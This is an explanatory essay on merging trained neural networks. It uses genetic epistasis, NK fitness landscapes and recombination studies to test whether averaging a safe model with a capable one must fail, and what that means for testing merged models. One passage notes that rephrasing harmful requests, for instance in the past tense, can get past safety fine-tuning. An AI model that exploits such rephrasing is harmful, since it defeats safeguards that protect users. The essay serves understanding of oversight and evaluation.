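# Why averaging or merging trained models sometimes fails, and what that means for oversight

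## Ways of combining trained models, and the argument that they must fail

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside them. A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through layers of multiplications and additions to produce an output. The adjustable numbers in those layers are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers, calculates a single number for how wrong they are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over a large and broad set of data produces a base model. Further training on a smaller, more specialised set is called fine-tuning. One base model can have thousands of fine-tuned versions, such as one that is good at writing code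 and another that is good at refusing requests for help with a crime.

Two such models' abilities can be combined by training the base model again on all the data, but merging avoids that retraining. *Model Merging*, a thesis by Crisostomi (2026), describes merging as combining networks directly in their weights, with no additional training data and little or no optimisation. The merged model sometimes keeps nearly all of its parents' abilities and is sometimes worse than either parent. An argument that borrows from evolutionary biology implies that this second outcome is unavoidable when one parent is safe and the other is capable.

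### Four ways of combining two models

The plainest method is weight averaging. Both parents must have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the merged model takes the mean of each pair. If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights and α is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1, then

merged = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂

and at α = ½ the parents count equally.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with the changes that fine-tuning makes. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, τ₁ = W₁ − W₀. To combine two fine-tunings, one adds both differences to the base:

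merged = W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

The coefficient λ sets how far to move from the base, and Ilharco and colleagues picked it by trying values on data held back from training. In their early tests on image classifiers, adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses a more general formula with a separate coefficient for each vector. If those coefficients add up to one, the result is a weighted average of the parents, so weight averaging is a special case of adding task vectors. Other coefficients allow longer or shorter steps away from the base.

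The other two methods do not change the models' weights. An output ensemble runs every model on the input and averages their answers or takes a vote. For language models, this usually means averaging the models' probabilities for the next word. Routing keeps the models separate and sends each input to the one best suited to it. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) uses "routing" more broadly, for any mixture of weights that changes with the input, with picking a single model as the extreme case.

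These methods can give very different results, even on a network small enough to check by hand. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b × the input. Both weights start at 1, and the task is to triple the input. One fine-tuning raises a to 3 and the other raises b to 3. Either change alone makes the output exactly three times the input.

| Model | a | b | Output for input 1 | Squared error |
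|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First parent | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second parent | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Task vectors added, λ = 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Task vectors added, λ ≈ 0.37 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3 | 0 |
| Output ensemble, or routing | – | – | 3 | 0 |

The average beats the base model but is worse than both parents because the two changes multiply. Raising b from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the output when a is 1, but 6 when a is 3. Adding the task vectors in full overshoots badly, but a smaller coefficient gives exactly the right answer. The ensemble and the router don't require a search for the right coefficient. This toy example proves only that these outcomes are possible, not how often they occur in networks with billions of weights.

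Much of the literature uses one of three refinements:

- TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, resets small changes to zero, picks for each weight the direction with the greater total change, and averages only the changes that agree with it.
- DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), drops a random share p of each task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p).
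- SLERP, which *SimMerge* (2026) applies layer by layer, moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, so that the weights do not shrink on the way.

### Why developers merge

The main reason to merge models, rather than ensemble them or route between them, is to save computation and memory. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a merged model takes no more computation to run than one of the models it was made from. An ensemble of ten models needs ten runs for every input. Routing needs fewer runs, but it requires keeping all the models in memory.

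Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, describes merging in a commercial product. Cohere started from one instruction-following model and fine-tuned six experts from it, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved text. It averaged the six into one model, trained six new experts from that model with reinforcement learning and related methods (which reward better outputs), and averaged again. Staff chose the mixing coefficients by hand and by brute-force search. They also tried SLERP and task vectors, which brought no significant improvement. Merging appealed to Cohere in large part because separate teams could each work on their own expert with their own data and settings.

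Some experts damaged the abilities of others when merged. Cohere calls these cases "collisions", and small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data were enough to cause one. The company looked for collisions by leaving out one expert at a time, and reduced them by mixing a little data from other domains into each expert's training. After the second merge, it trained the model further in a phase called polishing, which Cohere says had the biggest effect on whether the model responds safely and helpfully. So although one of the models merged into Command A was a safety model, the finished product is not clean evidence that averaging preserved the safety.

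A second case involves no such extra training. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications at T-Tech. They trained three experts, none of them a safety model, from one shared starting point. They then used SLERP to merge two of the experts, and again to merge the result with the third.

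| Test | General expert | Instruction expert | Function-calling expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company requests | 70.73 | 64.34 | 62.69 | 69.57 |
| Following instructions in Russian | 0.773 | 0.827 | 0.784 | 0.799 |
| Calling software functions, Russian | 55.59 | 59.78 | 66.73 | 65.96 |

On every row, the merged model does slightly worse than the specialist and better than the other two parents. A single model trained on all three goals at once, from the same starting point, scored 60.88 on the function-calling test, about five points below the merge. Another joint run roughly matched the merge overall, but it needed a different starting point and 1.7 times the training budget.

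### What "safe" and "capable" measure

In merging studies, "capable" means scoring well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used sixteen benchmarks to compare each merged model with both the base model and the best single fine-tuned model. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, since the averaged toy network above counts as a success compared with the base model but a failure compared with the best fine-tuned model.

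"Safe" has a less fixed meaning, and researchers measure it in different ways. Ilharco and colleagues generated a thousand texts with GPT-2, an early language model, and counted how many an automatic classifier flagged as toxic. Subtracting a task vector trained on toxic comments cut the share from 4.8% to 0.8%. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests for both toxicity and hazardous knowledge. Cohere looks for a balance between refusing too little and refusing too much, since a model that refuses everything is harmless but has no use. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) separately scores resistance to attacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and skill at recognising harmful ones. These separate scores showed that its merged models still refused requests but had largely lost the ability to recognise harmful ones.

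These are all rates of behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, so they don't reveal a model's aims. A model might refuse every harmful request in a test set for any number of reasons and get the same score. The rates are also shaky as measures of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, can get past safety fine-tuning. A "safe" parent model is therefore only one that did well on tests of this kind.

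Oversight here means people testing a model and deciding whether to use it, which can take far more work than merging. Cohere used about 500 separate metrics and says the bottleneck is evaluation, not merging.

### The argument

Biologists use the word epistasis for cases where the effect of one genetic change depends on which others are present. Carried over from genes to weights, the idea leads to an argument with four premises:

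1. What a change to some weights does depends on the other weights.
2. This dependence is strong enough that the points between two good models are worse than both.
3. A safe model and a capable model are such a pair.
4. No cheap step gets round the problem.

If all four hold, averaging cannot give a model that is both safe and capable.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the two-weight network illustrates it, but on its own it does little to support the conclusion. The same network also satisfies the second premise, since every point on the straight line between its parents has a higher loss than either parent. Yet the conclusion is false for this network, because a better choice of λ repairs the merge with almost no computation. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, especially on the word "cheap". Enough further training could presumably repair almost any merged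 model, so the premise is only plausible for steps that take far less computation than retraining, such as tuning a coefficient or trimming the task vectors.

The second premise cannot be true of all pairs of good models. Song and Zheng report that averaging networks trained independently from scratch typically causes a catastrophic loss of performance, while models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay close enough together to average well. Premise three concerns which kind of pair a safe model and a capable model form, and the answer probably depends on how developers made them.

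*Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes bad averages caused by parents in different low-loss regions from those caused by parents whose changes conflict. The second cause has little to do with the loss landscape between the parents. A safety model and a helpfulness model, for example, can give opposite answers to the same request, and no average will satisfy both. *SPO* (2024) took roughly this view when it advised against merging "inherently conflicting" language models. In its test, though, the harmless parent dominated, and the merged model was not worse than both parents in every way. That would still disappoint anyone who wanted a model that was both helpful and harmless, but it is not the failure that premise two predicts.

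The conclusion also applies only to averaging, not to output ensembles or routing. Because the claim is that such merges cannot succeed, one merged model that clearly passed both kinds of test would refute it, though the weaker claim that they usually fail could still be true.

### A separate claim about testing

People who make the first claim often also claim that test results for the parent models do not carry over to the merged model. This second claim may matter more to an overseer, and it can be true where the first is false.

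In the two-weight network, both parents triple their input, but their average quadruples it. If both fine-tunings had raised the weight a, the parents would have passed the same tests, and their average would also have tripled its input. An overseer therefore cannot use the parents' test results to predict which merged model they will produce.

Something similar happens with real models. Cohere found that giving an expert more weight usually improves the merged model in that expert's domain, but that the damage to other domains is "much less predictable". Tsymboi and colleagues merged the same kinds of experts with the same coefficients in three different orders, repeating each order with five sets of expert checkpoints. On an English function-calling test, the three orders averaged 72.19, 70.09 and 67.83. The best order produced a model good enough to deploy, and the team found it by building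 and testing all three.

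## Epistasis: when the effect of one change depends on another

The geneticist William Bateson used the word epistasis for one mutation masking the effect of another. The term now covers any case where the effect of one mutation depends on another, a usage that *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* traces back to Bateson's. The first premise of the argument against merging requires only this broader sense. The second premise requires a specific type of epistasis, the only type that can create a valley between two good parents.

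### The formula and its types

Take two positions in a genome, each of which comes in an original version (a, b) and a changed version (A, B). That gives four possible combinations, or genotypes: ab, Ab, aB and AB. Write f for fitness, an organism's success at surviving and reproducing, which experimenters often estimate from its growth rate. The epistasis between the two changes is

e = f(AB) − f(Ab) − f(aB) + f(ab)

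The same sum equals [f(AB) − f(aB)] − [f(Ab) − f(ab)], the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. If e is zero, the two effects add, and anyone who has measured three of the genotypes can calculate the fourth. The number of measurements this avoids grows quickly with the number of positions. Bank (2022), in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, gives the example of ten positions with 1,024 genotypes. Without epistasis, ten measurements are enough to predict them all, but if every genotype's fitness is random, an experimenter has to measure all 1,024.

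When e is not zero, biologists sort the cases by whether a change ever switches between helpful and harmful. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (Ribeca, Castro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the types in this table. The table's numbers are invented.

| Type | ab | Ab | aB | AB | e | Effect of each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No epistasis | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 | A always adds 0.2, B always adds 0.3 |
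| Magnitude | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | Both always help, but more when together |
| Simple sign | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | A harms without B and helps with it; B always helps |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Each harms alone and helps once the other is present |

The magnitude and simple sign rows have the same e, so e measures how strong an interaction is but does not identify its type. Identifying the type requires all four values.

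The last row has two peaks, ab (1.0) and AB (1.2). A peak is a genotype that is fitter than every genotype one change away from it. If changes happen one at a time and each must raise fitness, a population at ab will stay there, even though AB is fitter.

Now suppose each organism carries one copy of each gene, and an ab parent and an AB parent have offspring that inherit the two positions independently. Half of the offspring will have the same combination as one of the parents. The other half will be Ab or aB, with a fitness of 0.6 or 0.7, which is lower than either parent's. The second premise depends on this pattern.

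### Hybrid incompatibility

Mixing can also fail when there is no valley between the parents. Suppose a population of type ab splits in two. One half acquires A, the other acquires B, and neither change is harmful, so ab, Ab and aB all have a fitness of 1.0. If the two populations later interbreed, some of their offspring will be AB. Neither population has ever contained that combination, so natural selection has had no chance to remove it if it is harmful. If its fitness is 0.3, then e is −0.7.

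Biologists call this a Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility. It explains how two species can produce sterile or sickly hybrids even though neither lineage ever went through an unfit stage.

With the valley, every direct route from one parent to the other passes through an unfit genotype. With the incompatibility, there is a perfectly good route from Ab back to the ancestor ab and on to aB, and the problem is a combination that nobody has tested. Two models fine-tuned from one base resemble the second situation. The base is ab, the parents are Ab and aB, and adding both task vectors in full produces AB. If the result is bad, that does not show that the parents lie on separate peaks. (Weight averaging has no exact counterpart here, since offspring inherit whole versions of a gene, while an average takes half of each change.)

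### A measured case in yeast

Ono, Gerstein and Otto (2017) measured such interactions directly in *Widespread Genetic Incompatibilities between First-Step Mutations during Parallel Adaptation of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. They took four mutations that had arisen separately in yeast exposed to the antifungal drug nystatin, each in a different gene of the pathway that makes ergosterol, a component of the yeast cell membrane. They built all six double mutants and measured how fast each strain grew in a low dose of the drug. The table gives their results for yeast with one copy of each gene, as differences from the ancestor's maximum growth rate. The last figure in each row is the sum of the three before it.

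| Genes mutated | First alone | Second alone | Interaction (e) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *erg3*, *erg5* | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| *erg3*, *erg6* | +0.18 | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.13 |
| *erg3*, *erg7* | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.18 | +0.10 |
| *erg5*, *erg6* | +0.03 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| *erg5*, *erg7* | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| *erg6*, *erg7* | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.18 | +0.07 |

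If the effects of *erg6* and *erg7* added up, the double mutant would gain 0.25. It gained 0.07, less than either mutation gives alone. In yeast with two copies of each gene, the same pair had an interaction of −0.26, which cancelled the whole benefit. Ono and colleagues also classed *erg3* with *erg6* as reciprocal sign epistasis, although one of the comparisons supporting this is statistically significant only when outliers are removed. Two pairs out of six is a high rate, but it comes from four mutations in a single pathway.

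This experiment has both the valley and the untested combination. Selection had never acted on the double mutant, and the ancestor also grows more slowly than both single mutants, so each single mutant is a peak among the four genotypes. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) reports a more extreme pair of mutations in yeast that had evolved on scarce glucose for 448 generations. Mutations in the gene *MTH1* and extra copies of the genes *HXT6* and *HXT7* each arose several times, but never together in any strain the researchers examined. When they built the double mutant, it was less fit than the ancestor and both single mutants.

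Both of those changes raise the production of proteins that carry glucose into the cell, and Kvitek and Sherlock suspect that the double mutant makes too many. Similarly, in the two-weight network, two changes that were each the right size alone overshot the target together. Sherlock and Petrov (2017), in *Seeking Goldilocks During Evolution of Drug Resistance*, also interpret the nystatin results this way. In their account, the ergosterol pathway has a best level of activity, which depends on the dose of the drug. At much higher doses, the double mutants were the only strains that grew well. So the measured values of f, and therefore the type of epistasis, hold only for the conditions tested.

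### Why reciprocal sign epistasis is necessary for several peaks but not sufficient

In *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes*, Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues (2011) showed that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. A short argument is enough to prove this when each position has two versions and no two genotypes are equally fit.

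Among all the routes between two peaks that change one position at a time, we choose the one whose lowest point is highest. We call that lowest point L, and the genotypes just before and after it X and Y. Both are fitter than L, and each differs from L by one change. The genotype with both changes, M, is one step from X and one step from Y, so the route could go through M instead of L. If M were fitter than L, that route would be better, and we would have chosen it. M must therefore be less fit than L, so X and Y are both fitter than L and M. This pattern is called reciprocal sign epistasis. Starting from L, either change helps alone, but it harms once the other is present.

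Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, extended the result by showing that a landscape with n peaks needs at least n − 1 reciprocal sign epistatic interactions.

The reverse does not hold, because a third position can offer a way around the valley. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) illustrates this. The table below adds a position with versions c and C to the earlier two-peak example.

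| | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With c | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With C | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.15 |

The top row still shows reciprocal sign epistasis. But a population at abc can now gain C (1.05), then A (1.10), then B (1.15), and then lose C (1.20). Every step is uphill, and ABc is the only peak left.

Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that a landscape with many positions can have a single peak even when almost every pair of positions shows reciprocal sign epistasis. They also report that a landscape must have at least two peaks if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis and no simple sign epistasis. Measured landscapes seldom meet this condition. Ribeca and colleagues analysed a collection of small experimental landscapes and found that simple sign epistasis was much more common than reciprocal sign epistasis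 where interactions were weak, and at least about as common where they were strong.

Finding one blocked pair of changes therefore does not show that two models sit on separate peaks. But a detour only helps a process that moves step by step, such as evolution or further training. Plain averaging goes straight to one point, so a good route elsewhere does not help if that point is bad.

### How the scale of measurement matters

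The value of e also depends on the units of f. Suppose a base model gives the right answer to every question in a test with probability 0.2. Each of two fine-tunings doubles that probability to 0.4, and the two together double it twice, to 0.8. If the model picks its answers at random with these probabilities, they are also its expected accuracy, and

e = 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2

so the fine-tunings appear to reinforce each other. But developers often measure log-loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In base 2, the four log-losses are 2.32, 1.32, 1.32 and 0.32, and

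e = 0.32 − 1.32 − 1.32 + 2.32 = 0

Each fine-tuning lowers the logarithm of the loss by exactly 1, whether or not the other is present. The models are the same in both calculations, but the interaction disappears because effects that multiply on one scale add on its logarithm.

Neither scale is correct in general. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, note that geneticists usually expect effects to add when they measure growth rates and to multiply when they measure total population size. Many studies mix the two by predicting a product and then subtracting it from the observed value. This at least gives the right sign for interactions between two genes, but it may not for interactions among three. When Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast with a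 consistent formula, 12% changed sign.

*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined how often a change of scale makes an interaction disappear. It studied interactions between genes and sex, not between pairs of genes, but the arithmetic is the same. Across 32 human traits, it found 188 significant interactions on the usual scales. Taking logarithms removed 23% of them, and choosing the best from a wider family of rescalings removed 46%. A very strong interaction for height was among those that disappeared. Genes appear to change height by a percentage, which comes to more centimetres in men because men are taller on average.

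Rescaling cannot remove sign epistasis, as long as the new scale keeps the genotypes in the same order. If A makes things worse without B and better with B, it will still do so on the new scale. But some order-preserving scale will always remove magnitude epistasis between two changes. The second premise is about points that are worse than both parents, so it does not depend on whether we use, say, a probability or its logarithm.

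Whether two helpful changes become harmful together can still depend on what is being measured, because some measures don't preserve the order of the outputs. The outputs of the two-weight network were 1, 3, 3 and 9, and the effects of the two changes add exactly on a log scale. But the squared error is lowest when the output is 3, so on that measure each change helps alone and the two together do harm. Bank describes the same effect in biology, where mutations whose effects on a trait add up can interact in their effect on fitness if fitness is highest at an intermediate value of the trait. Accuracy and log-loss can also rank real models differently, since a model can answer more questions correctly and still be very confident in its wrong answers.

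### Pleiotropy and synergy

Pleiotropy, in which one change affects several traits, is easy to confuse with epistasis. Suppose safety fine-tuning adds 20 points to a model's safety score and takes 5 off its coding score, whatever else has been done to the model. Coding fine-tuning adds 15 points to the coding score and doesn't affect safety. A model with both changes gains 20 points on safety and 10 on coding. Its coding score is lower than the coding parent's, but e is zero on both scores because the gains are what you would predict by adding the two parents' changes. The loss in coding comes from the safety training alone, not from an interaction between the two changes. *Effects of Epistasis and Pleiotropy on Fitness Landscapes* (Østman, 2013) attributes the number of peaks in a landscape to epistasis and the range of heights to pleiotropy.

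Synergy, where two changes together do more than the sum of their separate effects, is a form of epistasis, but it doesn't have to block any path. In the magnitude row of the first table, each change helps on its own and the two help more together, so every route leads uphill to AB. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) explains more generally that magnitude epistasis closes no path completely, while sign epistasis does. Negative epistasis can also be harmless. Kvitek and Sherlock found three pairs of mutations whose combined benefit was less than the sum of their separate benefits, yet each double mutant was fitter than both single mutants.

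With synergy, mixing does harm when it breaks up a combination that works only as a whole. *Comprehensive survey of condition-specific reproductive isolation reveals genetic incompatibility in yeast* describes a natural example. One mutation puts a premature stop signal in a gene that yeast needs in order to grow on foods such as glycerol. Another lets the cell read through such signals. Parents with both mutations or neither can grow on these foods, but offspring that inherit only the stop signal cannot.

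We can calculate the average effect of mixing on fitness from e. When ab and AB parents breed, the offspring with new combinations are on average e/2 less fit than the parents. In the two-peak example, average fitness falls by 0.45, from 1.1 to 0.65. The same interaction has the opposite effect when the parents are Ab and aB. Their offspring with new combinations are on average e/2 fitter than the parents, so mixing lowers average fitness only if e is negative.

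## The NK model of rugged landscapes, and what mixing does on them

Two positions have only four genotypes, so a small table can show everything that mixing them might produce. A hundred positions have too many genotypes to list or measure, so biologists often generate large landscapes at random and study their statistics. The NK model is a standard way to do this, and it lets the researcher choose how many positions interact.

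### How the model works

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out the extreme case, in which each genotype has a random fitness that has nothing to do with the fitness of its neighbours. The adjustable version followed within two years. As Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, define it, a genotype has N positions, each of which is 0 or 1 in the simplest version. Every position makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and on the states of K other positions. Adding up the contributions gives the fitness of the genotype s:

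f(s) = f₁(s₁ and K others) + f₂(s₂ and K others) + … + f_N(s_N and K others)

Each position has its own contribution table, with one entry for every combination of the K + 1 states that affect it. The researcher fills these 2^(K+1) entries with random numbers. For N = 10 and K = 2, there are ten tables of eight entries, and finding the fitness of any of the 1,024 genotypes takes ten look-ups and a sum. The K other positions that affect a given position can be its nearest neighbours, a random selection, or the rest of a closed group.

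Kauffman and Weinberger chose random numbers because they thought real interactions were too complex to write down. They hoped the statistics of the landscape would be accurate even though no individual entry would be.

### What K changes

When K = 0, no position affects another's contribution to fitness. The only peak has every position in its better state, and each change towards it raises fitness.

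When K = N − 1, every position affects every other, so a single change replaces all N contributions with new random numbers. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. The genotype and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the fittest of the group, so the probability that it is a peak is 1/(N + 1). With 2^N genotypes, the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 93 for N = 10.

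Between these extremes, changing one position replaces its own contribution and, on average, those of K others. The remaining N − K − 1 contributions stay as they were. The correlation between the fitness of neighbouring genotypes is therefore roughly 1 − (K + 1)/N. Counting peaks is harder, but Schmiegelt and Krug (2013), in *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes*, give an exact formula for landscapes made of closed groups, where each position interacts with every member of its own group and with nothing else. The expected number of peaks is 2^N/(K + 2)^(N/(K+1)). They found that this is also a good approximation when the K others are random or adjacent. For N = 10 it gives the following:

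| K | Groups | Correlation between neighbours | Expected peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ten single positions | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | Five pairs | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | Two groups of five | 0.5 | 28.4 |
| 9 | One group of ten | 0 | 93.1 |

Even weak interaction produces a huge number of peaks when N is large. If a hundred positions interact only within fifty separate pairs, the landscape has about 1.8 million peaks on average, although the fitness values of neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.98.

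The best mathematical support for the second premise, that the points between two good models are worse than both, comes from landscapes where K is a fixed share of N. In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) proved that these landscapes have exponentially many genotypes that are close to the maximum fitness and differ from one another at about half their positions. If K is more than about 17% of N, any route between two genotypes very close to the maximum must either drop in fitness or change about half the positions in one step. But they also proved that if K is a small enough share of N, a route that stays at a given level of fitness very probably exists.

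### Where the cut falls

The number of peaks on a landscape is a poor guide to what happens when two parents mix, as a small example shows. The landscape has four positions in two pairs, so N = 4 and K = 1. A pair scores 0.6 if it is 00, 1.0 if it is 11, and 0.2 if it is 01 or 10, and each position contributes half of its pair's score. We chose these numbers by hand instead of at random. Each pair shows reciprocal sign epistasis, with e = 1.2, and the landscape has four peaks: 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111.

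The parents are 0011 and 1100, which both score 1.6. Crossover makes offspring by taking the value at each position from one parent or the other. In the simplest kind, the offspring copies one parent up to some point and the other parent after it.

| Where the cut falls | Offspring | Fitness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the pairs | 1111 and 0000 | 2.0 and 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Inside the first pair | 0100 and 1011 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.0 |
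| Inside the second pair | 0010 and 1101 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Each position chosen at random | All 16 genotypes | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1.0 |

Every row has the same parents and interaction strength. Swapping whole pairs does not reduce fitness on average and can produce the best genotype on the landscape. A cut inside a pair always makes the offspring less fit than both parents. The position of the cut determines whether there is a loss, and e determines its size, which averages e/2 = 0.6 for a cut pair.

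This holds for any landscape made of closed groups. Schmiegelt and Krug note that a genotype is a peak on such a landscape exactly when every group in it is at its own peak, so exchanging whole groups between two peaks always gives another peak, however strong the interactions within the groups are. The first premise, that the effect of a change depends on the other weights, can therefore hold very strongly without mixing doing any harm. Anyone arguing that mixing must fail also has to show that it breaks up groups that work together.

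### When recombination helps a population

Biologists call the shuffling of parents' genes recombination. Crona (2018), in *Recombination and peak jumping*, simulated it on a landscape much like the one above, with peaks of fitness 1.2 at 1100 and 0011, and the best genotype, with fitness 3, at 1111. Most of the genotypes between them had a fitness of 0.1. Each offspring took each position at random from either parent, so most crosses broke up the good combinations. Populations without recombination almost never reached 1111, but those with a little recombination often did. On several landscapes, one individual in ten million recombining per generation was enough.

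More recombination was not always better, because 1111 also has to survive mating with other genotypes. Crona proved that its share of the population should grow if the proportion of individuals that recombine is below

(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the highest and second-highest fitness. With values of 3 and 1.2, the limit is 43%. If the best genotype has a fitness of only 1.3, the limit falls to 4%.

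Crona designed these landscapes so that the two peaks contain all the parts of the best genotype. Measured landscapes may not have this property. In *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape*, de Visser, Park and Krug (2008) analysed two sets of 32 strains of the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. Each set contained every combination of five mutations, four of which were common to both sets. Every mutation was harmful on its own, but adding one to a strain that already had others raised the growth rate in about 30% of cases. The original strain, with no mutations, was the fittest in both sets. The first set had three other peaks and the second had two, but only one of these five remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

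They then simulated populations that started with all five mutations, treating every measured difference as real. Crossing the lower peaks could not produce the original strain directly, since any two of them shared at least one mutation. In general, recombination slowed adaptation. A genotype that has just escaped a peak is rare, so it nearly always mates with the majority still on that peak, and its offspring lose the new combination. In very large populations on the second landscape, a recombination rate of 10% or more prevented escape. Recombination helped populations reach the best genotype on only one of the two landscapes, and only at some rates.

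A much larger landscape gave the opposite result. *Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1* (Moradigaravand, Kouyos and colleagues, 2014) used a statistical model of how 1,859 mutations affect the virus's ability to replicate, fitted to data from about 70,000 sequences. Recombination sped up adaptation over a wide range of conditions, even though the mutations interact extensively. But the model includes only pairwise interactions and explains 55% of the variation in fitness, so the real landscape may be more rugged than the fitted one.

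The timing of the comparison may also explain some of the disagreement. *Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* (Nowak, Neidhart and colleagues, 2014) simulated populations with and without recombination on random landscapes of 16 positions. On rugged landscapes, the recombining populations often pulled ahead for a while by combining helpful mutations from different individuals. They then got stuck on local peaks, and the populations without recombination always eventually overtook them. NK landscapes produced the same pattern. Moradigaravand and colleagues compared the two kinds of population after 100 generations, so their result does not rule out a later reversal.

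These simulations follow populations, which produce many offspring and lose the bad ones to selection, so they don't measure the quality of a single cross. In the four-position example, choosing each position at random can produce sixteen genotypes, of which one is better than the parents, two match them and thirteen are worse. Recombination could still be very useful to a population there, because the one good offspring can spread. A developer who merges two models once gets only one offspring. Evidence that recombination helps or traps populations therefore doesn't show whether a typical merge will work. Building several merged models and testing them all, as Tsymboi and colleagues did with their three merge orders, is closer to what evolution does.

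### Crossover and blending

Crossover gives each position a value from one of the parents, whereas weight averaging usually gives each weight a value that neither parent had. The average of 0011 and 1100 is ½, ½, ½, ½, which is not a genotype. Kauffman and Levin describe a fitness landscape as discrete, with values defined only at separate points, so the NK model does not assign a fitness to the average.

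One could fill in the gaps, but the result depends on how one does it. Let x and y be the two positions of a pair, and allow them to take any value from 0 to 1. Here are two possible rules for the pair's score:

- Rule A: 0.6(1 − x)(1 − y) + 0.2x(1 − y) + 0.2(1 − x)y + xy
- Rule B: 0.6 + 0.2(x + y) − 0.6|x − y|

Rules A and B both give 0.6 for 00, 1.0 for 11, and 0.2 for 01 and 10, so they agree on all sixteen genotypes. The parents each have a fitness of 1.6. For their average, rule A gives 0.5 per pair, a total of only 1.0, while rule B gives 0.8 per pair, a total of 1.6. Knowing the exact fitness of every genotype is therefore not enough to tell whether averaging works. Under rule B, fitness stays at 1.6 along the whole straight line between the parents, because the rule penalises only a mismatch within a pair, and averaging these parents keeps the two halves of each pair equal.

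Blending inheritance, a common nineteenth-century theory that biologists later abandoned, resembles averaging. It held that offspring are intermediate between their parents, so a red flower crossed with a white one would give pink. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this idea to attack Darwin's theory of natural selection. If one individual is born with a useful new trait and mates with an ordinary partner, their offspring would have half of the trait and their grandchildren a quarter. After ten generations less than a thousandth would be left, giving selection almost nothing to act on. Darwin told Alfred Russel Wallace in 1869 that Jenkin's arguments had convinced him.

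Genetics later solved the problem by showing that genes do not blend. A plant with one red and one white version of a gene may have pink flowers, but it passes on one version or the other intact, so its offspring can have fully red flowers.

Weights do blend, so Jenkin's arithmetic applies to them. If n parents come from the same base model W₀, their plain average is

W₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/n

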